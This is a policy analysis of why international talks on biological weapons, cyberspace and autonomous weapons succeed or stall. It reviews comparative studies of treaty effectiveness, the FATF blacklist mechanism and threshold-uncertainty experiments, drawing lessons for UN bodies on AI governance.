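Governments have discussed how to verify the ban on biological weapons since 1991, how states should behave in cyberspace since 2004, and what to do about autonomous weapons since 2014. None of these talks has yet added a binding obligation. In all three, governments meet regularly with the help of a few UN staff and decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. Because no strong institution supports them, these talks resemble the Global Dialogue more closely than the ozone or acid rain meetings do.

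| | Biological weapons | Cyberspace | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Strengthen an existing ban | Agree on responsible conduct by states | Discuss, and since 2023 draft, elements of a possible instrument |
| Meetings | Yearly meeting of parties; 15 days a year of working group talks since 2023; review about every five years | Six expert groups, 2004–2021; two groups open to all states, 2019–2025; permanent mechanism from 2026 | About two weeks a year; review every five years |
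| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus on content, but the General Assembly can create a group by vote | Consensus |
| Staff | Four | A few UN disarmament officials | A few UN disarmament officials |

### A ban that nobody can check

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its 189 parties to develop, make, acquire or keep biological weapons. It provides for no inspections. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may hold a veto.

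The Biological Weapons Convention could do little against a state determined to cheat. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Since 1987 the parties have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories, but the Soviet Union filed them while its programme was running. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) gives 113 as the record number of reports for one year, so even in that year two in five parties sent none.

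The most serious attempt to close the gap began with VEREX, a group of government experts that studied whether verification was feasible and concluded that useful measures were available. The Arms Control Association reports that a special conference accepted this conclusion, and in 1995 governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol. Supporters of an AI panel hope its findings will lead to negotiations in the same way.

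More than 50 states regularly took part in the talks on a biological weapons protocol, according to Rissanen's *A Turning Point to Nowhere* (2001). On 25 July 2001, after 23 sessions, the United States rejected the chair's draft and the talks collapsed. The United States objected that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to the US government news release *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001). The first objection had some merit, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a small laboratory can hold a dangerous quantity of a biological agent. Some observers also thought that other governments would have blocked the draft if the United States had not.

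The other states could not carry on without the United States. *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's CBW Events reports on BWC meetings, argues that they could have done so if the group had not needed consensus, and that several delegates had wanted to. There would then have been a protocol, though its inspections would not have covered the very large American biotechnology industry.

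At the end of 2001 the United States proposed closing the negotiating group, which no other country favoured. It wanted yearly meetings instead, which could convene groups of experts, the Arms Control Association reported. A year later the parties agreed to hold similar annual meetings to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on topics such as laboratory security and codes of conduct for scientists. The wording is close to the "common understandings" that governments are to seek in the Global Dialogue.

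The meetings helped governments compare their laws and safety rules, but they could not settle accusations. In 2022 Russia formally accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. The parties held a special consultation but reached no agreement. In the Security Council, only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. Most governments found the charge unconvincing, but nobody had the authority to inspect the laboratories.

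The BWC's record can still be defended. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Military doubts about such weapons probably helped too, and the United States had renounced them in 1969, before the treaty existed. The convention's share of the credit more plausibly belongs to the ban itself than to the yearly meetings about it.

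### Trying to add a scientific committee

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its tasks included designing a mechanism for scientific advice, and after four years the parties have mostly agreed on a design. A committee of up to 25 experts, serving in a personal capacity, would work alongside a larger review group. States would receive a report every year and a compilation every five years.

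Many of the disputes resembled those in the negotiations on the UN Scientific Panel. Delegates disagreed about whether the scientists' reports needed consensus, although many who wanted consensus would have accepted a report that set out conflicting views. According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), they also debated whether a government could replace its own expert mid-term, which would make the expert look like a government representative. The United States wanted to delete references to geographical and gender balance. Delegates also asked what would happen to an expert who hid a conflict of interest, but had no answer.

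Delegates to the working group had agreed on about half the draft report by December 2025 and three-quarters by February 2026. In August the support unit put the figure at 93.5 per cent, including passages agreed only informally. But the parties accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will accept the whole, so if they can't agree on the remaining 6.5 per cent, they aren't bound by the rest. The chair had put off some of the hardest questions, including trade sanctions and the future role of consensus. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, and the United States raised several in August. The last five days of talks are due to start on 7 December 2026.

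The General Assembly, by contrast, decides by vote, so it could appoint the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel over the objections of two states, less than six months after creating the panel. The BWC's parties have spent four years trying to agree on a committee. If they succeed, the committee would have every party's acceptance, an advantage the Assembly could not provide.

The need for consensus has also left the yearly meetings with little substance. Russia objects to the way observers may take part, so the parties have been unable to adopt rules of procedure since 2022. Their December 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days, but they opened and closed it on the first day, after 90 minutes of private talks (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). Delegations submitted their planned speeches in writing.

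### What four people can do

Unlike the ban on chemical weapons, the BWC has no organisation to implement it. It has a support unit, created in 2006, which had three staff members until the parties added a fourth in 2022. The unit prepares the meetings, collects the annual reports, runs a database of requests for help, and arranges for experts from poorer countries to attend. Thirty-three of these experts attended the August 2026 session with funding from a few governments and the European Union. A staff this small can keep the treaty's formal processes running for 189 parties.

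The unit can't make up for governments' lack of experience and staff. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught diplomats how scientific advice works. By February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those present had that training, because foreign ministries move their staff every few years. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) found that the loss of experience showed in what delegates said. When the chair split the August talks into parallel groups, some delegations with only one person available could not follow them all. The UN's AI bodies, which also depend on borrowed staff, are likely to face both problems.

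### Cyberspace: norms without judges

Russia put the security of information technology on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. It wanted a treaty, while the United States and its allies preferred to apply existing law. The Assembly repeatedly asked small groups of government-appointed experts, 15 at first and later 25, to study the subject and write a report by consensus. Unlike the members of the UN Scientific Panel, these experts represented their governments in practice, though not officially.

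The first UN expert group on cyberspace failed to agree in 2005. A later group's 2013 report affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do online. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under these norms, a state should not damage another state's critical infrastructure in violation of international law, attack another state's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its own territory for wrongful acts online. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the 2015 report.

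The next group ended without agreement in June 2017. Western experts wanted the report to explain how the right of self-defence, the law of armed conflict and the right to take countermeasures apply to cyber operations. Cuba objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war. The American expert replied that some governments seemed to think they were free to act there without limits. The general statement of 2013 had left room for both views, but the experts could not agree on more precise wording.

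The talks survived because the General Assembly could restart them by vote. In 2018 it adopted two rival resolutions. The Russian one created a working group open to every UN member, and the American one created another small expert group. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the 2015 norms, though they could easily have produced competing rules. As a result, a text written by 20 governments now had the support of nearly all governments.

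A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025 and continued its work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a serious incident, and more than 100 states joined. In July 2025, on the last day of its mandate, it agreed on a permanent "Global Mechanism", with a week-long plenary each year, two thematic groups and a review every five years. Decisions still require consensus, and the norms remain voluntary.

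Evidence that states keep these norms is weak. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In June 2017, four days after the expert group's last session, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage the US government estimated at $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had hidden in the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently in preparation for a conflict. China denied the allegation.

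These cases show that powerful states break the norms, but not how often they would attack without them, because nobody can count the operations governments considered and dropped. Attackers also hide, and their governments deny responsibility, so the evidence for even the known cases comes largely from rival intelligence services.

A bilateral deal offers a somewhat better test. In September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply by 2016. But the decline had begun in 2014, after the United States charged five Chinese officers, and the presidents made their promise while the United States was threatening sanctions. By 2018 the American government was complaining that the theft continued. Pressure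 from one powerful state seems to have achieved more than the UN text, though the effect did not last.

The norms have been more useful for naming violations than for preventing them. When hackers disabled Albanian government services in 2022, the United States blamed Iran and cited the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. Albania broke off relations with Iran. It might have done so without the norms, but its allies already had a standard to cite.

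### Autonomous weapons: one word in one night

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular arms. Informal meetings began in 2014 and a formal expert group took over in 2017, although its first session was cancelled because too many states had not paid their contributions. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

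In 2023 the parties told the group to draft "elements of an instrument" and report to the review conference in November 2026, leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. This mandate gave the talks a text and a deadline, which they had lacked for nine years. The group adopted a report in September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as heavily watered down. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but gives the most detailed account of the wording governments discussed.

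Support for negotiations was broad. Fifty states, including France and Germany, asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference. But before the conference opened, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia, both major arms producers, looked set to oppose negotiations.

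On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. During the last night its supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The parties adopted the text shortly before five on Saturday, 21 November.

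The parties' decision keeps the talks going but leaves open the legal status of any result. All 128 parties will have to agree to each further step. Russia did most of the objecting in the final hours, so other reluctant governments did not have to. A consensus rule hides how many states oppose a proposal, because one refusal is enough to block it.

The rule does not always prevent agreement. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The United States had been developing such weapons, but dropped its opposition that year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's statement that the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. This is nearly right, since the binding protocol added in 2003 covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war but bans no weapon. Armies could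 give up blinding lasers more easily than they can give up drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link.

### What separates productive talks from idle ones

A mandate to agree on something helps. The cyber experts had to write a report, and in four of six attempts they did. The BWC's yearly meetings after 2002 could fulfil their mandate by holding a discussion. Russia's resistance to the word "negotiate" suggests that its diplomats thought the mandate mattered. But the BWC protocol talks had as strong a mandate as any and a nearly complete text, and they still failed.

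Deadlines bring out final compromises, as CBW Events observes of the BWC, though talks also fail because too much is left for the last days. A deadline's effect also depends on what objectors lose if it passes. When the BWC working group missed its target of finishing in 2025, the parties added another session, and those who had refused to agree lost nothing. The cyber group's mandate, by contrast, was due to end in July 2025. Western governments had already won large majorities in the General Assembly for their own plan for a permanent forum, so if Russia had refused to agree, it might have ended up with a forum designed by its rivals. That probably made agreement more attractive to Russia than another failure.

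Voting can therefore be useful even when governments do not settle the content by vote. They can vote to create a forum or to adopt a finished text that has been blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The vote could not compel states to ratify the treaty, which has still not entered into force because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

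That treaty also shows how a technical body can prepare for negotiations. From 1976, a group of government seismologists in Geneva worked out how to detect underground explosions and exchanged data in worldwide trials, even when the superpowers were not seriously negotiating a ban. By the time negotiations began in 1994, the group had designed and tested much of the monitoring system. None of the three processes in the table has had such a group for long. VEREX finished its work in under two years, and the cyber and CCW groups consist mainly of diplomats and lawyers. The UN Scientific Panel can review research on how to verify limits on AI, but it has no mandate to run trials as the seismologists did.

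The interests of the great powers explain more of the results than any of these procedures. Russia and the United States both wanted a place to discuss cyber operations and were content with norms that left their own operations largely unrestricted. Neither wanted to give up autonomous weapons as a military option. The United States, which perhaps had the most to lose from inspections, stopped supporting the BWC protocol. Good procedure seems to help governments reach agreements that the main powers can already accept, but to do little when those powers object.

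### Do talks take the place of action?

Critics of such forums argue that they let governments appear busy while the weapons spread. The BWC's history gives this argument some support, because the country that had rejected inspections proposed yearly meetings in their place. During 12 years of talks on autonomous weapons, AI-assisted targeting has come into use on the battlefield. Governments that oppose a treaty on these weapons can also point to the CCW as the proper place to discuss one.

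Defenders reply that talks preserve norms, contacts and texts until politics changes, and there is evidence for this too. The cyber norms agreed in 2015 survived the breakdown of talks in 2017, and the seismologists' design was kept for years until there was a treaty to use it. In 2022 the BWC's parties put verification back on the agenda after a deadlock that the conference's president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, dated to 2001. In 2025 the United States itself proposed using AI to help verify the ban, and promoted the idea at that December's BWC meeting. But texts become less useful as technology changes. An inspection procedure drafted for the laboratories of 2001 would need extensive rewriting today, and a text on AI might become outdated much faster.

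Whether talks displace action depends on what governments would otherwise have done. The yearly BWC meetings probably displaced little, because the United States would have rejected the protocol with or without them. The CCW is a harder case, because many governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have spent years waiting for those that don't. They could have negotiated elsewhere. After earlier CCW talks on landmines disappointed them, a group of states negotiated a ban outside the CCW in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. An agreement on autonomous weapons or the most capable AI systems that left out those three would leave out much of the problem. Delay therefore does the most harm where a smaller group could achieve something useful alone, such as common rules for testing AI models, but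 waits until everyone is ready.

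## Statistical comparisons across treaties and organisations

Several research teams have scored dozens of treaties and organisations to look for features that the successful ones share. None of their samples includes an arrangement quite like the UN's AI bodies, which are not based on a treaty. The comparisons can still help test the common beliefs that agreements need legal force to work and that shared knowledge makes governments act.

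### What treaties achieve on average

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first attempt to pool the quantitative research on the effects of treaties. Hoffman explains in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and kept 224 studies. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties. Success meant a measurable change in the intended direction, for example in trade, health or human rights.

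The results were mostly discouraging. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less.

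For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with larger effects. This weakens the case for the UN's AI bodies, which can offer transparency at most. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to achieve less.

The effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. This finding is more favourable to talks, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating may itself change how governments behave. But governments may also sign treaties when they have already decided to change course.

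Trade may be an exception because its treaties partly enforce themselves. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has an interest in the others' compliance. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. Restraint in AI development could resemble either case, depending on whether states can make their own restraint conditional on others' restraint.

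The weakest step in the study is putting the results on a common scale. To combine findings on subjects as different as tariffs and torture, the team used Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If one treaty cuts pollution by 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.25, it scores 4. If another cuts it by 20 per cent with a standard error of 20, it scores only 1. Trade economists have decades of figures for most pairs of countries, so their studies can detect small effects that studies in other fields would miss. Some of the most successful treaties are also hard to study this way because, as with the Montreal Protocol, every state joined and left no outsiders for comparison.

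In its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team said it would compare treaties by policy field, enforcement and number of parties. Announcing these comparisons in advance reduces the risk that the researchers picked out striking patterns afterwards. But the plan counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, while the summary's examples are sanctions and expulsion, so it is unclear what the finding implies for a body that publishes a list of offenders.

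The study shows that legal force alone is a poor guarantee of success. Its sample includes only treaties, so it can't show whether non-binding bodies do better or worse.

### Shared knowledge in environmental agreements

Specialists who scored environmental agreements case by case reached a more favourable verdict. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two collections of such scores. A regime here means an agreement together with the rules and bodies that carry it out. The Oslo-Seattle project covers 14 regimes, divided into 37 usable cases. The International Regimes Database, which Breitmeier and Young built with Michael Zürn, covers 23 regimes in 92 parts. Two experts independently scored most of these parts, producing 172 sets of scores.

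The two projects measured success differently. Oslo-Seattle's coders estimated how states would have behaved without the regime and how close the regime had come to the best outcome those states could have achieved together. The database's experts recorded whether states complied and whether the problem improved, then judged how much the regime had contributed.

The table gives average correlations, calculated after controlling for one other factor at a time. A correlation of 0 means no association, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

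| Feature | Changed behaviour (Oslo-Seattle) | Solved the problem (Oslo-Seattle) | Contributed to compliance (database) | Improved the problem (database) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem poorly understood | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Regime improved knowledge | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Majority voting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Demanding, detailed rules | – | – | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legally binding rules | – | – | 0.05 | −0.27 |

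Knowledge stands out among the factors, though the evidence is less solid than the first column suggests. When Breitmeier and colleagues considered several factors at once, a regime's contribution to knowledge still clearly predicted changes in behaviour in the Oslo-Seattle data, but in the database it predicted neither compliance nor improvement. They also looked for combinations of features associated with success. A good understanding of the problem was part of every successful combination in the database and all but one in the Oslo-Seattle data, but it was not enough by itself.

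How much knowledge helps depends on the capacity of the institution and on whether states' interests clash. In the Oslo-Seattle data, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 when a capable institution faced a fairly well understood problem on which states' interests did not clash, and 1 to 8 when a weak institution faced a poorly understood problem on which they did. The risks of advanced AI look more like the second case. An expert panel could improve the odds by reducing the uncertainty, but it would not resolve the conflict of interests or strengthen the institution.

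The evidence on monitoring is thinner. Joint monitoring and assessment are among the activities that seemed to make regimes more effective over time, but the comparison does not estimate the effect of monitoring separately. It also does not settle whether punishing violators works better than helping them comply, in contrast to Hoffman's finding on enforcement.

Binding rules made little difference to compliance and were associated with less improvement in the problem. One possible reason is that governments are more reluctant to bind themselves to demanding rules. Majority voting helped mainly where the states that wanted action were also powerful. This matters for AI because developing countries have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly, while the leading AI developers are based elsewhere.

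The main weakness is the reliance on expert judgment. Someone who believes that a regime succeeded may also remember its science as better than it was, which would make the two scores correlate. Two experts' scores for the same case also don't count as two independent cases. The researchers' model failed to predict any of the declines in regimes from one period to the next. And every regime in the sample rests on a legally binding agreement, so there was always a treaty that the scientific findings could inform. The results therefore give more direct support for adding a panel to an agreement than for having a panel without one.

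### Independence on paper and in practice

Governments fought hard over their influence on the UN Scientific Panel. *Beyond Institutional Design*, a 2017 study by Ranjit Lall, examines whether such influence harms an organisation. Lall, who later co-wrote the plan for a 40-state council to oversee the Panel, compared 53 international organisations using performance ratings by the governments of Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most of the ratings covered whether an organisation achieved its goals, used money well and responded to the people affected by its work.

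Lall measured organisations' independence on paper, using their formal rules, and in practice, using their accounts and a survey of their heads. Both measures covered whether staff set the agenda, whether a single government could block decisions, and whether money came from sources other than states. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.35).

Independence in practice predicted better performance in five of six statistical models, each based on one government's ratings or on an average across governments. The exception was the model based on Denmark's ratings, which covered only 17 organisations. Independence on paper did not predict better performance in any of the six models.

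The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) are UN agencies with similar mandates, nearly universal membership and about 4,000 full-time staff each. The FAO's constitution provides for majority voting and lets its director-general propose the programme of work, but in practice committees of government delegates propose it and decisions require consensus. By contrast, WFP staff write their own plans, and during the Cold War they pushed through food projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite American opposition. Among 50 organisations rated by Britain and Australia, the WFP ranked eighth and the FAO fifth from the bottom.

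Success might also cause independence, if governments interfere less with organisations that perform well. Lall tried to rule this out by using only the variation in independence that the technical complexity of an organisation's work could explain. The result held, but the weakest step is the assumption that technical work doesn't improve performance in some other way. Technical organisations may, for example, attract more capable staff. Lall's 2023 book, *Making International Institutions Work*, extends the comparison to 54 institutions and adds case studies from global health.

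The lack of a government approval step therefore protects the UN Scientific Panel's independence less than it seems to. Governments could still influence the Panel through its funding, its borrowed staff or the choice of its next members. Non-governmental funding counts as a source of independence in the study, but it also carries a risk for the Panel, because the richest likely donors include the companies whose products it assesses.

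### Organisations that meet without doing their work

An organisation can also fail without shutting down. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 international organisations that tried to promote free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. About 52 per cent were alive, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept operating without making progress on their mandates.

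An organisation counted as alive if it was active and its members traded with one another at least as much as a gravity model predicted, and as a zombie if they traded less. Gravity models estimate trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a common language. Gray attributes the differences largely to whether a secretariat can attract good staff and act without political interference. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. As poverty and crime worsened there, it struggled to fill senior posts.

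The measure of success is rough. In any gravity model, many groups of countries will fall below the prediction whatever their organisations do, and members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation. The measure also ignores achievements outside trade. The West African body ECOWAS did little for trade but developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping arrangements. The figure of 38 per cent is therefore a poor forecast for an AI forum, but the distinction behind it is useful, because a yearly meeting that takes place on schedule shows only that the forum has survived.

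Survival isn't guaranteed either. *Death of international organizations* reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died.

### A list that banks act on

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven leading economies created in 1989 to fight money laundering, is the main example of international rules that work without binding law. Its 40 recommendations are not treaty law, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow them. The political scientist Julia Morse, Lall's co-author on the council plan, explained why in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and a later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

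The mechanism works in six steps:

1. FATF's members agree on standards specific enough to check, such as making the financing of terrorism a crime.
2. Officials from other governments visit a country, rate its laws and how well it applies them, and publish the ratings.
3. A country with serious gaps gets time to fix them. If it doesn't, FATF puts it on a public list, usually with an action plan.
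4. Foreign banks treat the listing as a sign of risk. They check payments more closely, charge more, or stop dealing with the country's banks.
5. Local banks and businesses lose money and press their government to act.
6. The government changes its laws or practice, assessors confirm the change, and FATF removes the country from the list.

FATF listed Thailand in 2010 and issued a more serious warning in 2012. Thailand passed a law against terrorist financing early in 2013 and left the list that June. Morse compared many countries and found that listing made governments more likely to adopt such laws.

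Evidence on the market pressure is mixed. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when FATF puts a country on its "grey list". Matthew Collin and colleagues found in 2016 that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments. Some studies of earlier lists found little or no effect on bank flows. Governments may also respond to the threat of losses before any occur.

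FATF has had a much clearer effect on national laws than on crime. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to apply them effectively. Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the worldwide effort against money laundering affected less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances.

Binding law also matters in the fourth step. Banks care about FATF's lists partly because regulators in the United States and Europe can penalise them for handling dirty money. FATF's example therefore shows that an international body can be effective without treaty powers, but somebody may still need to impose penalties. This fits the pooled treaty evidence, in which enforcement mattered and legal form alone did not.

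### What a list for AI would need

An AI equivalent would first need a standard that assessors could check. They could establish whether a country requires developers to report serious incidents or let outsiders test powerful models, but "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to assess. They would also need access to officials, companies and records, which governments would have to grant to a body other than the UN Scientific Panel.

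The list would also need readers who could withhold business. Insurers could refuse cover, large customers could buy elsewhere, and suppliers of chips or cloud computing could demand more safeguards. They would have little reason to do so unless ignoring the list exposed them to lawsuits, fines or losses. Liability rules in a few large markets might therefore contribute more than another UN resolution.

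The hardest problem is that the pressure works best on those who most need foreign markets. FATF's lists have mainly named smaller economies. Its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not list the country. The leading AI developers are based in countries that could also resist a listing. Naming individual companies might work better, since even a large developer needs customers and insurance. Naming countries could also cut poor states off from AI services because their regulators lack staff, which would defeat one of the Global Dialogue's main purposes.

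### Why weak bodies can look worse than they are

Comparing the success rates of strong and weak institutions can mislead because of what researchers call selection. Governments often create weak bodies where cooperation is hard and accept binding rules where they already agree.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose governments face 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. Without any institution, they would solve 60 per cent of the easy problems and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Treaties and weak bodies each raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, but governments use treaties mostly for easy problems and weak bodies mostly for hard ones.

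| Institution | Easy problems | Hard problems | Solved with the institution | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 40 | 10 | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Weak body | 10 | 40 | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The treaties appear twice as successful, although each kind of institution added five solutions. Someone who counted only the problems governments solved would seriously underestimate what the weak bodies contributed.

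Selection can also make weak bodies look more effective than they are, if governments use them for coordination problems, which need little enforcement. Governments might also set up a weak body to deflect pressure for a stronger one, in which case they partly intend it to fail. Gray doubts that this is common among economic organisations, since states would be unlikely to rent offices and hire staff for a body they expected to fail. This argument is weaker for the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting that relies on borrowed staff and so costs far less.

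Researchers have partial remedies. Breitmeier and colleagues accounted for how much states' interests conflicted, but relied on experts' judgments of that conflict. FATF made countries eligible for closer review if they failed at least 10 of 16 important recommendations, which allowed Morse to compare listed countries with others that had similar shortcomings. Researchers can't make such a comparison for the UN's AI bodies, because every country has the same Panel and Dialogue. They can, however, vary the information that individual policymakers receive.

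## Experiments: do expert findings change decisions?

Each controlled experiment tests one step, such as reading a report, changing one's mind, adopting a policy or cooperating with others. Researchers randomly assign people to receive different information, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the information. But most participants are students, local officials or members of the public, who don't negotiate on behalf of a country.

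### Groups facing a shared disaster

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) used a game to test Barrett's claim that states will restrain themselves if they know precisely where a catastrophe begins. In the game, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player received €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for restraint. A player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group's total contribution fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15 from a separate fund of €20.

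Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these figures, but nobody had to keep a pledge. The players therefore had rough equivalents of an expert assessment and a non-binding dialogue, but nothing equivalent to a treaty.

In a second experiment, with 500 students, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how far uncertainty about the threshold had to fall before groups cooperated. The table combines the two experiments, which had ten groups per condition.

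| What players knew about the threshold | Loss per player | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | €15 | 8 | 98% |
| Exactly 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €15 | 4 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €15 | 0 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €15 | 0 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 | 18% |
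| Between 100 and 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, as the theory predicts, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups contributed fewer than 80 on average, too little to avoid disaster even at the lowest possible threshold. If all ten players had given all their chips, they would have been certain to avoid disaster and each would have left with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had given anything.

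Barrett and Dannenberg had calculated that cooperation should break down once the range was wider than about 16 chips. When the range was narrowed from 100 chips to 20, no group avoided the catastrophe. When it was narrowed to 10, four groups were certain to avoid it and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance. Results for the two conditions that the experiments share are identical, so the second experiment probably reused groups from the first. If so, the evidence for the sudden change comes from fewer groups than the two totals suggest.

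Groups that knew the threshold were still vulnerable to one unreliable member. Two groups failed despite knowing both the threshold and the loss exactly, and in each, a single player gave far less than promised. In a questionnaire, players who knew the threshold mostly said they made pledges to signal what they would do, while those who faced a wide range of possible thresholds mostly said they made them to get others to contribute more.

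### Warnings that arrive halfway

A panel's findings usually arrive after governments have settled into a pattern of behaviour. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, built this delay into a longer game, played by 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in it lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

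Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The chance was 42 per cent for groups that received no warning, 38 per cent for groups that received the vaguer warning and 61 per cent for groups that received the more precise one. The more precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game, but its effect on the chance of avoiding disaster was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten groups in each condition.

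Groups with no warning knew even less about the threshold than Barrett and Dannenberg's groups but did better, partly because their range of possible thresholds started at zero. Contributing $101 out of a possible $240 gave them a 42 per cent chance of safety, whereas the first 100 chips in Barrett and Dannenberg's game gave no chance at all. Results from such games therefore depend on where the range begins as well as how wide it is, so they can't provide a figure for how precise a report on AI would have to be.

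Groups that received the precise warning could have made themselves completely safe by contributing $132, or $22 per player. Only two of the ten did so. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If governments behaved like this, they might plan only for a panel's central estimate, even if the panel also published a range.

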